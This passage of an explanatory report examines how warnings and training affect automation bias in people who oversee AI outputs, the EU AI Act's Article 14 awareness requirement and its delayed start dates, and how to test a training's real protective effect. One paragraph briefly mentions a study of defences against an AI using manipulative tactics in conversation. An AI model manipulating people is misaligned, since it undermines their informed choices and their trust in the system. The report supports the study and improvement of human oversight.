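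The extra vigilance may also fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a blatant defect, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, though those 11 cases came from only six people. Overall, participants fixed silent defects about as often after seeing a blatant one (40%) as before (39%).

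Warnings can also stop people from accepting good arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from the consensus among economists. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to persuade them of the consensus view. It was less persuasive when they first read a warning that its training data favoured the opposing party.

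Asking people whether they feel more aware is a poor way to test a warning. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tried several defences against manipulative tactics in conversations with an AI. None measurably raised people's reported awareness of the tactics, but one, a warning that appeared at the relevant moment, made people less likely to comply.

### The EU's awareness requirement

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14(4)(b) of the EU's AI Act nevertheless requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that helps overseers keep in mind that they might trust the output automatically or too much.

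The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and asylum, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the requirement starts on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the requirement starts for them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

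In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how to enforce such a rule. They expect some providers to treat it as a duty to display a notice, and argue that this would not be enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also note that the provision addresses providers, while the organisations that use the systems control many of the causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. Those organisations would also be the ones to adopt the measures Mitchell and colleagues recommend, which include teaching overseers to recognise fatigue and rotating them between tasks.

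A violation would be difficult to prove because, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain, a single decision will rarely show automation bias, restaging the work as an experiment is expensive, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could look at what overseers had learned about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps might show that an overseer barely looked, but not whether one who took longer was aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers might encourage overseers to reject too many of the AI's outputs.

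A randomised test would give better evidence. Some overseers would receive the training or warning and others would not, and both groups would judge planted items with and without the AI's output. If F is the false acceptance rate, then:

protection = (F with AI − F alone) for untrained overseers − (F with AI − F alone) for trained overseers

Vicente and Matute's third experiment came close to this design but had no unaided group that didn't receive the warning.

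In the invented example of 100 outputs, the AI's arguments raised false acceptance from 40% to 65%. If they raised it only to 50% among trained reviewers, the training would have removed 15 of the 25 percentage points. But suppose the trained reviewers who see the arguments also accept only 65 of the 80 right outputs, compared with 72 for untrained reviewers. Their sensitivity is then 0.89, almost the same as the untrained reviewers' 0.90, and their accuracy is 75% instead of 79%. The training has made them more suspicious of all outputs but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. It is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

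The team should repeat the test some weeks later, after reviewers have gone back to ordinary work in which the AI is usually right.
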